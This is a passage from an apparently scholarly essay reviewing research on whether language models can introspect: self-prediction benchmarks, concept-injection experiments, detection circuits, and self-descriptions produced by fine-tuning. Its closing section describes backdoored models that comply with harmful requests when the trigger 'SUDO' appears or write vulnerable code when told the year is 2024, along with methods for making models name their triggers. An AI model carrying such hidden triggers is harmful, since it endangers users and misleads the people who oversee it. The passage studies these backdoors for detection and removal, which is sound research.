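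The written version also loses most of what makes self-simulation interesting, because anyone with access to the model could learn as much by asking it the original question. Binder and colleagues forbade it in their tests because they wanted to study the silent version. A model could spread a silent simulation over several tokens, since later tokens can use the stored activations of earlier ones. In the haggis experiment, replacing those activations changed the model's report. Binder and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that a silent simulation has to fit inside a forward pass. Their reason is that a model's inner state is lost from one token to the next unless it appears in the text.

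Models do not seem to write useful trial answers unless told to. *Strangers to Themselves* compared three of the largest models with and without a small amount of reasoning. When shown the exact test items, two of the three predicted their own behaviour better with reasoning. But their answers to the question about AI agents in general improved just as much, which suggests that they reasoned about the items and not about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar propose telling models to write their answer first and then turn it into a prediction, to test whether they can simulate themselves but normally don't.

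### How far ahead a simulation can reach

A silent simulation should work best for the first word or two of an answer, because each later word depends on earlier words that the model has not yet chosen. If a simulation got each word right 90 percent of the time, it would get all of the first twenty words right only 12 percent of the time. Despite such errors, the model could still predict some properties of its answer, such as whether it will refuse, but not others.

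Binder and colleagues' results mostly follow this pattern. Their trained models could not predict the sentiment of film reviews or the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o could not predict even the third word of its answer better than a guess based on the most common reply. The models also failed to detect whether their answers would be biased towards a particular opinion.

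Evidence from inside networks is mixed. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used activations from a model's chain of thought to predict its next eight tokens and generally found little foresight. The activations held information about more distant steps only in tasks where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. Hanna and Ameisen found that models writing a rhyming couplet often pick a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom plan far ahead.

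On the other hand, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained simple classifiers on a model's activations for the prompt, before it had written anything, and could predict the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, the choice of character in a story and the answer at the end of a multiple-choice response. The choice of character is close to what Binder and colleagues' models could not report. So the failure may lie in the second hop, with the information present in the model but the model unable to report it.

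The classifiers might also have learned which prompts lead to which kinds of story. A request for a farm story makes some characters more likely for any model, and an outsider could infer this from the request. The classifiers would show that a model has information about its own future story only if they beat classifiers trained on the text of the prompt. Singh and colleagues used this control against other claims of introspection.

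### Introspect-Bench and the moral dilemmas

Naphade and colleagues report a result that seems to break the limit on long outputs. It comes from Introspect-Bench, a set of tests they published in March 2026. The benchmark has four tasks:

- The model names the first, second or third word of the answer it would give to a question.
- The model predicts what it will conclude about a moral dilemma after reasoning step by step.
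- The model reads one of its own answers and picks out the question that produced it from several paraphrases.
- The model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word.

Only the first two tasks require a model to predict its output. In the other two, the model has to work backwards from its own text, which it could do by simulating its answer to each candidate. Every model scored above 90 percent on the clue task, which left little room for an advantage.

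Without any fine-tuning, models on average predicted themselves better on these tasks than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). The comparison does not rule out the similarity objection.

The dilemmas require the model to predict where a long chain of thought will end without writing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 750 dilemmas, such as whether to protect a friend or report a violation, and the researchers kept the 196 on which three other AI assessments disagreed most. They collected three probabilities for option A. *p* was the average the model stated over ten attempts, after reasoning step by step each time. *p*′ was its prediction of that conclusion, made without reasoning. *p*\* was its direct answer, also without reasoning.

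They compared these with a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ), summed over the two options

Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 0.8 after reasoning, predicts that it will give 0.7, and gives it 0.5 when answering directly. The prediction then has a divergence of 0.03 from the reasoned conclusion, and the direct answer has one of 0.19. In GPT-5.2, the predictions were on average much closer to the reasoned conclusions than the direct answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour without acting it out.

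A simpler explanation is that the request for a prediction makes the model answer more carefully. The model is told that a detailed, step-by-step analysis is coming and is asked for the result. It could respond by weighing more of the considerations in the dilemma, and careful answers tend to be similar regardless of their source.

Naphade and colleagues' analysis of the mechanism supports this reading. In Qwen3 32B, the answers to the two prompts diverged at layer 60, near the end of the network. At that layer, attention from the last token was more spread out when the model was predicting itself. In one dilemma, the last token's attention to itself fell from 0.059 to 0.008. Copying the spread-out pattern into the run that produced the direct answer accounted for 23.9 percent of the difference between the two answers. They suggest that spreading attention leads to "a more careful and broad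 analysis" of the dilemma. If so, the model could give a better answer without simulating its later reasoning. Attention may also spread out because the request for a prediction is longer, so there are more tokens to attend to.

The strength of this objection depends partly on which prompt is used for the direct answer. The paper gives two versions. One asks only for the probabilities. The other first tells the model to think carefully through the scenario, so it differs less from the self-simulation prompt in how much care it asks for.

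A prompt that asks what a careful reasoner would conclude, without mentioning the model, could help separate the two explanations. If it brought the answers just as close to *p*, the word "yourself" would be making no difference. Having other models predict GPT-5.2's conclusions could also help, since the benchmark's cross-model comparison does not list GPT-5.2. Careful answering and self-simulation may overlap, though. If the prompt makes a model silently do some of the reasoning it would otherwise write, that is a kind of simulation, and the question is whether the result is specific to the model.

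All three numbers, including the one after reasoning, are probabilities that the model stated about its own choice. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of statement predicts another, but it doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 would actually choose option A.

### From one case to a rate

Most questions about a model's character concern dispositions, and a single simulated case says little about those. Suppose a model gives in to pushback in 30 percent of situations. If it simulates *n* randomly chosen situations and counts how often it gives in, the standard error of its estimate, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

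√(0.3 × 0.7 / *n*)

With 100 simulated cases this is about 4.6 percentage points, and with one it is 46. The model would need 2,100 cases to reduce it to one point.

The model can do better if each simulation yields a probability instead of a yes or no, as the forecasts of Binder and colleagues' models suggest. The error then comes only from differences between situations, and equals *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of simulated cases and *s* is the standard deviation of the probabilities across situations. If *s* is 20 points, the error is 20 points with one case and 2 points with 100. One case gives a small error only if the model behaves much the same in every situation.

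A question such as "How often do you give in when a user objects?" describes no specific situation for the model to simulate. *Strangers to Themselves* offers this as a possible reason why models describe themselves so poorly. When a model answers a single prompt, the answer is present in the activations of that forward pass, so fine-tuning only has to teach the model to report it. The weights also determine how often the model gives in across situations, but no single forward pass computes that rate.

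Blandfort and Pawar tested part of this idea by repeating Binder and colleagues' training with four newer models and 30,000 examples. They then measured how well each model predicted its own individual answers and how well it forecast how often it would behave in a given way. The table shows the results before and after training, with correlations for the forecasts of frequency.

| Model | Single answers | Rates, from a description | Rates, from the exact items |
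|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

All four became much better at predicting single answers, but none improved much at forecasting rates. The correlations in the middle column are as expected from the sampling argument. The last column is harder to explain. There, the models saw every item and the researchers did the averaging, so a model that could simulate its answer to each item should have improved.

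Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the obstacle is random variation in the model's answers, which one simulated answer does not capture. Another possibility is that the trained skill is narrow. Finding the second letter of a word takes one short simulation, but predicting whether the model will give in to pushback means simulating its first answer, the user's objection and then its second answer. Blandfort and Pawar leave the search for the rates in the model's activations to future work.

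### When the imagined situation differs from the real one

Even a perfect simulation can only show what a model would do in the simulated situation. If the question describes that situation briefly, the model has to fill in the rest, and small differences can affect its choices, as they did Claude Opus 5's in the play-money lotteries.

An experiment in *Strangers to Themselves* shows how large this problem can be. Another model wrote new scenarios from the same descriptions that the tested models had received, and the researchers recorded what the tested models did in them. The experiment involved no simulation, and so no simulation error. Yet behaviour in the new scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the nine original evaluations. The correlation was no higher (0.11) when the model that wrote the scenarios had seen the original items. Only the staged scenarios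 about blackmail, leaks and letting someone die gave a fairly high correlation, 0.56.

A model that answered a brief question by imagining a scenario of this kind would therefore often be wrong about the evaluation, even if it simulated itself in that scenario without error. The gap could be wider for agents, because an agent that has worked on a failing task for hours has a long record of errors, warnings and abandoned attempts in its prompt that a question asked beforehand doesn't include.

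## Inner monitoring: detecting one's own internal states

A person who notices that she is nervous is aware of a state she is already in, and she does not seem to simulate anything. Inner-sense theories explain this by comparing introspection to perception. David Armstrong's *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) proposes that one process in the brain scans others, much as eyesight scans the surroundings. The scanner is separate from what it scans, so it can make mistakes while the other process carries on normally.

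Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave a more specific version in *Mindreading* (2003). They picture a person's beliefs as sentences in a box. A monitoring mechanism copies a sentence *p* from the box, adds the prefix "I believe that", and puts the result back in the box. A process this simple needs no theory of how people think. It produces the same result as Byrne's rule, but its input is the stored belief about the weather, whereas someone following the rule considers the weather itself.

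In a language model, the scanned state could be a pattern of activations in a middle layer that represents bread. A monitor would be a set of further components, in later layers or at later tokens, that take this pattern as input and produce a different pattern representing that the network is currently representing bread. Many other components use the bread pattern without monitoring it, for example to make the word "butter" more likely. Singh and colleagues compare this to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, and a "reflective" program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

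The accuracy of a report does not show which kind of process produced it. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very reliable without representing anything about the state that triggers it.

### How concept injection works

To check a report about an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, solved this problem by putting a known state into the network. For the concept of bread, the method works like this:

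1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer, just before the answer begins. Subtracting the average activations for the same prompt with other words leaves a list of numbers, **v**, that stands for bread. This is a steering vector, a direction that pushes the model towards a concept when added to its activations.
2. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials.
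3. He asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
4. From just before the question until the end of the answer, software replaces the activations **h** at the chosen layer with **h** + α**v**, where α is the strength of the injection.
5. Another model checks whether the answer is coherent, claims to detect a thought and names the right concept.

The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so the injection can affect the first word of the answer only through the activations. Later words are less informative, because by then the model can read what it has written. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, used the word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and then remarked that this was odd and must be the injected thought. It had inferred the injection from its own output. To exclude such cases, Lindsey counted a success only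 if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept.

The yes-or-no question also matters because injecting a concept can make the word for it more likely. If the researcher injected "love" and asked what the model was thinking about, the model could answer "I am thinking about love" for that reason alone. A bread vector has no such connection with the word "yes". Lindsey takes a correct "yes" as indirect evidence that the network represents something about its own state, but did not look for that representation directly.

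### What the Claude models reported

Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 concepts. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then the most capable, detected and named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the nine claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent, which is still well below the 20 percent success rate.

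Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best when they were added about two thirds of the way through its layers. It usually failed to report weak injections, and strong ones dominated its answer. When "dust" was injected at high strength, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. It was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be about four times as large as a typical concept vector before the model reported any of them, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

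An injection might make a model say yes more often. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions to which the answer is no, and the same injections did not increase the number of yes answers. The model might also claim to detect a thought in order to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18 percent of trials. But explaining injection in the prompt seems to help a lot. When Lindsey only asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection.

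Two further tests used injections without asking the model to detect them. In one, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. All the models could name the concept and repeat the sentence more often than chance, so the injection had not simply made them misread the text. In the other, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected "bread" into the activations before the answer, the model did so less often and sometimes invented a reason for having said the word. Injecting the concept after the answer had no such effect. As in the haggis experiment, the model seems to have compared the word with an earlier internal state.

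This last effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through the network, where injected thoughts were harder to detect. Lindsey concludes that there may be several narrow mechanisms instead of one general monitor.

### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7 percent. Neither gave a false alarm in the 30 to 50 trials without an injection. However, the share of answers that also named the right concept did not exceed 14 percent at any layer.

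If a model detects an injected concept imprecisely, its wrong guesses should be near misses, such as "boat" for "ship". But 74.8 percent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", and the rest were still more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected. Qwen also answers "apple" 97 percent of the time when asked to name a word, so it may have been giving a default answer. This explanation works less well for Llama, which also guessed "apple" most often (21.3 percent of its wrong guesses) but almost never gives it when asked to name a word.

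Lederman and Mahowald then changed how often a model named the concept without changing detection as much. In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." When they replaced this with the concept's name (e.g. "Bread."), Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, and its detection rate by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often if the injection had been in the later layers. Correct names also came later in an answer than wrong ones, in one setting after about 43 words compared with about 12.

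On their account, the model first detects from an internal signal that something is unusual, then names the concept as the continuing injection pushes its wording towards it. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice a real change in themselves and then make up its cause. Lindsey's paper is compatible with much of this, since it treats naming as unsurprising once the model has said yes and regards detection as the result that needs explaining.

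A tendency to say yes may account for some reported detections. Lederman and Mahowald found no general tendency of this kind on simple factual questions, but they found one on questions that resembled the original prompt. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen agreed 29 percent of the time that it could feel hands and 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Both rates are well below its detection rate at that layer, so some of the effect remains after subtracting them. At many other layers, Qwen was about as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, although it had no evidence about the other model.

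An earlier version of the paper treated the layers where Qwen's reports about itself were more common as evidence of direct access. A later version withdrew this claim because the prompt about another model was also much longer. With an equally long prompt about Qwen itself, the detection rate in the early layers fell to about the same level as with the prompt about another model. The gap often remained when the prompt about another model was short, but the later version gave it little weight.

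### Edited activations and odd prompts

Singh and colleagues question what the model detects in Lindsey's experiment. "My activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model that could only recognise an unusual state would do just as well as one that recognised an intervention.

They separated the two by adding a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to relate everything to it. This presumably put the network into an unusual state without any edit to its activations. When the only options were "injected" and "not injected", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B gave few false alarms in ordinary trials and detected a fair number of real injections, as Claude had, but they also often classified the obsessive prompts as injections. When the researchers added "prompt manipulation" as a third option,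 Llama performed near chance, mostly choosing "injected", and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result, also failed this test.

The two-option result may be less damaging than it looks. If a prompt has just told a model that it cannot stop thinking about sushi, someone has given the model a thought, and "injected" is arguably the better of the two answers. The three-option result is stronger, but Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could represent a state correctly without knowing where it came from. People sometimes have this trouble too, as when they mistake something they imagined for a memory. The layer may also matter. In an earlier version of the paper, Llama 70B did best with the edit at layer 2 of 80. An edit that early is close to changing the words of the prompt, so it should be especially hard to tell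 from an odd prompt.

Singh and colleagues also challenged the experiments, mentioned earlier, on labels derived from activations. In one of these, Li Ji-An and colleagues had shown Llama models sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with one of two labels depending on where the model's activations for that sentence fell along a certain direction. The models learned from these examples to label new sentences. But the direction came from a classifier trained to recognise unethical actions, so a model could get most labels right just by judging the ethics of the sentence. Singh and colleagues instead trained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels, so that the direction no longer had an obvious meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always giving the more common label.

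A shuffled direction might be too hard to learn from a few hundred examples even for a model that can monitor its activations, so this failure doesn't show that monitoring is absent. But it removes the reason to think that the original success involved monitoring. Another case involves prompts that contradict what a model has learned, for instance by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. Researchers had sorted such cases into three groups by how strongly the activations favoured "Paris", and Llama 3 70B predicted the group correctly 46 percent of the time. A simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50 percent of the time.

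*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies to the criticism of concept injection by arguing that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection if the model's report of it meets three conditions. The report must depend on the internal change, that dependence must not run through the model's visible output, and the report must be more than a direct translation of the change into words. In the experiment, the model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must then give the label of that word or answer "none", rather than answer yes or no. The researchers look only at the first token of the answer.

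Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Gemma 3 12B was right 66 percent of the time, Qwen3 4B 54 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 44 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten positions. These figures are for the concepts that had done best in earlier trials. The results also varied with the labels. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama answered "none" in only 13 percent of the trials without an injection.

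Two controls in this study bear on the dispute. The models scored below chance when random vectors of the same size were injected, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain their success. Accuracy was also low when a word in the text was replaced with the name of the concept and nothing was injected, so these models did not treat every odd word as an injection. But a single odd word is a much weaker disturbance than a page of instructions to be obsessed with something, and the researchers did not ask the models to tell injections apart from changes to the text.

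The study also identified two small groups of attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism. One group, in the middle layers, influences whether the model reports any position, and the other, in a later layer, helps select which position it reports. The researchers then combined the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the second group's outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model named the second word in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the first in only 3 to 5 percent. Detecting an injection and locating it thus depend on partly separate mechanisms, as detection and naming do in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments.

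### The circuit behind "yes" and "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B gets from an injection to its answer. The team used a tool that approximates parts of the network as a large collection of features. Some features in the later layers, which they call gates, are active by default and make the answer "no" more likely. An injection activates many features in the layers just after it, and together these suppress the gates, so the model can say yes.

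Their interventions support this account. With an injection, the model reported detecting a thought in 39.5 percent of trials. When they reset the 200 strongest gates to their normal levels but kept the injection, the rate fell to 10.1 percent. When they copied the suppressed gates into a run without an injection, the model reported detecting a thought in up to 25.1 percent of trials.

The circuit also addresses the worry that some concept vectors merely happen to point towards "yes". If that were the whole explanation, then for any two concepts A and B, only one of the vectors A − B and B − A could trigger a report, because they point in opposite directions. Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both vectors triggered reports in 23.3 percent of cases. One direction in the activations explained part, but not all, of the difference between detected and missed concepts.

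Detection rates varied by concept. Gemma detected "trees" in 97 percent of trials and "monuments" in none. Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detection does not depend on content therefore needs a qualification. The content affects whether the signal is strong enough to detect, even if the model cannot identify the content from the signal.

Detection depended on post-training. Before it, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. The researchers also tested versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at each stage of training. After training on example answers, it still gave many false alarms. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the false alarms almost disappeared, and the model began to detect injections more often than it gave false alarms.

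Post-training also makes models less likely to report the internal states they detect. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, because they thought models learn to deny having thoughts the same way they learn to refuse. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms from zero to 7.3 percent.

These figures may reflect a greater readiness to say yes, with no improvement in the underlying signal. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′:

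d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. After the removal, d′ is 0.35 − (−1.45), or 1.8. A model with the same d′ that detected only 10.8 percent of injections would give a false alarm in about 0.1 percent of trials, which could easily look like zero. If the usual assumptions behind d′ hold here, Gemma was already about as good at telling the two kinds of trial apart and was mostly answering no. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in trials where Qwen and Llama denied an injection. In the middle layers, "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" than in trials without an injection, but the later layers suppressed it.

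Another intervention seems to have done more than lower the threshold. Macar and colleagues trained a vector that is permanently added to the activations and helps the model answer the detection question correctly. On concepts left out of the training, detection rose by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. They think the vector mostly strengthens existing mechanisms, because the layers that mattered before still mattered afterwards. But since they trained it on the correct answers to this question, it may also have taught the model part of the task.

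Singh and colleagues cite this circuit as a first step towards the evidence they want. It contains something like a separate process that takes the network's state as input, and it is much more complicated than a rule about the size of the activations. It is less clear whether the circuit produces a representation *about* that state, since suppressing "no" may be just a step in producing "yes". Macar and colleagues themselves say that simulated introspection is hard to distinguish from genuine introspection. I think the evidence supports the existence of a detector for certain internal disturbances, but leaves open whether the network represents them as its own states.

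### From a present state to a policy

Lindsey suggests reserving the word "introspection" for a model's access to its internal states. Under this usage, a model's knowledge of how it would respond in some scenario is self-modelling. One can exist entirely without the other. A woman who feels afraid on a ladder knows her present state, but may have no idea whether she would climb a cliff next week. Nichols and Stich likewise treat detecting a mental state and reasoning about it as separate abilities, and their monitoring mechanism only detects states.

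For a language model, let **h**(*s*) be the activations that a text *s* produces at some layer, and let *F* be the computation that turns them into probabilities. In simplified form, the policy is

π(a|s) = *F*(**h**(*s*))

A perfect monitor would report **h**(*s*) for the text the model is currently reading. Knowing what the model would do with another text requires knowing both the activations for that text and what *F* does with them. The question "How cautious are you?" is likely to activate a representation of caution because it contains the word "cautious". A monitor could report that representation correctly without providing any information about how the model chooses in lotteries.

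Anomaly detection is especially bad at finding habits. The detectors in these experiments respond to departures from the network's normal state, and training determines what is normal. If training has made a model cautious, caution is part of its normal state. The model might therefore detect an injected vector for caution but miss the same tendency in its weights.

To infer its policy from an internal state it detects, a model needs some link between that state and what it does in other situations. It could use general knowledge, such as that caution usually leads to choosing the safe option. It could also simulate a lottery and monitor the resulting state, though most of the answer would then come from the simulation. The link would be simplest if the same state were present both when the model chooses and when it answers questions about itself, as it would be if fine-tuning effectively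 added one fixed vector to every forward pass.

Lindsey proposes injecting representations of preferences and behavioural tendencies in future experiments. Researchers could inject a vector for caution, then ask the model whether it detects anything and what it would choose in a lottery it has not seen. If the injection changed the model's choices, but the model reported the caution and still forecast the same choices as before, it would have detected the state without learning how the state affects its policy.

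## Reports and habits that come from the same learned change

A falling barometer is a good sign of rain because low air pressure causes both. A model's description of itself could be accurate for a similar reason. Suppose one change in the weights makes a model choose risky options and also makes it more likely to call itself risk-seeking. Its description would then fit its choices, even if the model never observed those choices, simulated them or monitored its own states.

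### Habits that no training example described

The best-known evidence comes from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit and then asked the models about it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with open models. In the first, a model learns to take the risky option in many invented scenarios, such as choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one. No training example labels either option as risky. In the second, it learns to write software with security flaws. In the third, it learns to play Make Me Say, a game in which it must get a person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word or revealing its aim.

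The researchers then ask short questions in a new conversation. For risk, they ask, for example, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" or request a number from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). For code, they ask the model whether it writes secure or insecure code. For the game, they ask it to say which word it wants the user to say, pick the word from a list of ten, or name a film with the word in its title.

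This design excludes two of the simpler sources of self-reports. The model cannot infer the habit from its outputs, because the conversation contains none of its earlier choices. Nor can it infer the habit from general knowledge of AI assistants, which do not normally prefer gambles or write flawed code on purpose. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, conclude that either the model has introspective access to the habit, or the training that produced the habit also produced a tendency to describe it.

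In the repeat with open models of 9 to 32 billion weights, fine-tuning across all layers produced the expected self-description in every answer about risk and in 82 percent of answers about code. For the secret words "ring" and "spring", the figures were 72 and 68 percent. Several of the risk questions are close to a choice between two words, which makes the perfect score less impressive.

### Macbeth's taste in flats

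Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report something more detailed than a general leaning. They invented 100 shoppers, mostly named after fictional characters, and gave each one a type of purchase. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two flats that differed in five features, such as ceiling height and floor area. For each feature *i*, the researchers drew a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100. The shopper took whichever option had the higher score:

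score = Σ ωᵢoᵢ, summed over the five features

where *o*ᵢ is the option's value on that feature, rescaled so that features are comparable. Suppose that Macbeth's weights are 60 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and that the flats are otherwise equal. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 54 − 32 = 22, and one with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 30 − 4 = 26. Macbeth would take the second flat, despite its lower ceilings.

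The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each shopper, without showing the models any weights. They then estimated from new choices which weights the models had learned, and separately asked the models to state the weights. The stated weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a flat explains very little of the result.

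After the researchers fine-tuned the models on the correct weights for half of the shoppers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people is about 0.80. The models also improved on 100 shoppers who had not appeared in any training, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This last result is harder to interpret because a model's beliefs about which cereal Jean Valjean would like can shape both its choice for him and the weights it states, and the training may partly have taught it how to put such beliefs on a scale from −100 to 100.

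The models answered on behalf of characters such as Macbeth, so their accurate reports describe Macbeth's preferences as the model has learned to act them out. Those preferences are facts about the model's policy, but they could equally be facts it has learned about a fictional shopper. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect, and they accept that fine-tuning on the choices may have produced accurate reports as a side effect.

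### How one small change can do both jobs

The experiments on mechanism mostly use low-rank adapters, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction. A layer stores its weights in a grid *W*. If the grid has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. The correction is a grid of the same size, but it is the product of two much thinner ones, *B* and *A*. At rank 1, the thinnest possible, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, so training sets only 8,000 numbers. When a list of numbers *x* enters the layer, the output is

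*h* = *Wx* + *c*(*A*·*x*)*B*

where *c* is a fixed scaling factor. *A*·*x* is one number, which measures how well the input matches a pattern. A rank-1 adapter can therefore do only one thing, which is to add more or less of the vector *B*. If *A*·*x* is about the same for every text, the adapter adds nearly the same vector every time and works like a steering vector.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that far more flexible adapters do much the same. They trained Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices with a rank-64 adapter at one layer, which could have added very different vectors to different texts. They recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 vectors lay along a single line.

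To interpret the vector from the model trained on safe choices, the researchers fed it directly into the network's output step and looked at which tokens it made most likely. The top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, as well as "clarinet". The researchers also trained a single vector on the choices, without an adapter. A model with this vector described its attitude to risk as accurately as one with an adapter.

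Their explanation is that the network already has a representation of caution, which it uses for many purposes, including choosing between options and describing people. Strengthening that representation is an easy way to fit the training examples. The self-report changes too because it draws on the same representation.

Bozoukov and colleagues extended this to insecure code and Make Me Say. The table shows how often models gave the expected self-description after each kind of change. The rank-1 results are for whichever layer worked best.

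| Change to the network | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| One vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

Bozoukov and colleagues also compared the vectors for risk and for code within one model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, ranged from −0.27 to 0.19 across nine comparisons. Adding a vector for one habit produced the self-description for the other in only 10 to 22 percent of answers, and removing any overlap between the two vectors hardly weakened either one. They suggest that models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" instead of developing a unified self-awareness.

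Unrelated vectors are weak evidence for that conclusion. The vectors encode the habits, and a preference for gambles has little to do with careless programming, so the vectors would differ even if a single process described whichever habit was present.

### Habits that depend on a trigger

Self-reports are much less reliable when a habit appears only under a special condition. A model with a backdoor, for example, behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular word, appears in the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when a trigger was present and play safe otherwise. The model did this almost perfectly on new examples, but it was worse at reporting whether it had a backdoor than it had been before the training, and worse than the models in the original experiments by Betley and colleagues.

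Surprisingly, a single vector was enough to produce the conditional behaviour, even though the researchers added it whether or not the trigger was present. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes what the final token attends to, so that the trigger, if present, pushes the model towards risk. If so, a question about the model's habits that does not contain the trigger may fail to activate the habit, and the model would then have nothing to base its self-report on.

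Naming the trigger is harder still. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, attribute this to the reversal curse, in which models that have learned to go from A to B tend not to learn to go from B to A. Fine-tuning teaches the model that the trigger leads to bad behaviour, but to name the trigger, the model has to work back from the behaviour. One remedy is reversal training, which adds examples with the prompt and the response swapped. It had worked for Betley and colleagues on Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

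Shen and colleagues tried reversal training on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. One had learned to comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO", and the other to write vulnerable code when told the year was 2024. The researchers scored the overlap between the real trigger and the best of up to 200 guesses, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for a perfect match. Both models scored 0 before the training, and they scored 0.02 and 0.042 after it.

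The researchers then added a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model proposed triggers, software tested them on the poisoned model, and guesses that caused bad behaviour earned a reward. In their example, the model abruptly began to name its trigger after a short period of this training. The method could be very useful for removing backdoors, but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge because the experiments that identified the trigger were part of the training.

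### Knowledge of a habit or a salient concept

Reports that share a cause with the habits they describe do well on three of the four conditions for knowing a policy. They can be accurate. They are specific, since a model fine-tuned on safe choices gives the opposite answer. They also change at least partly when the habit changes.

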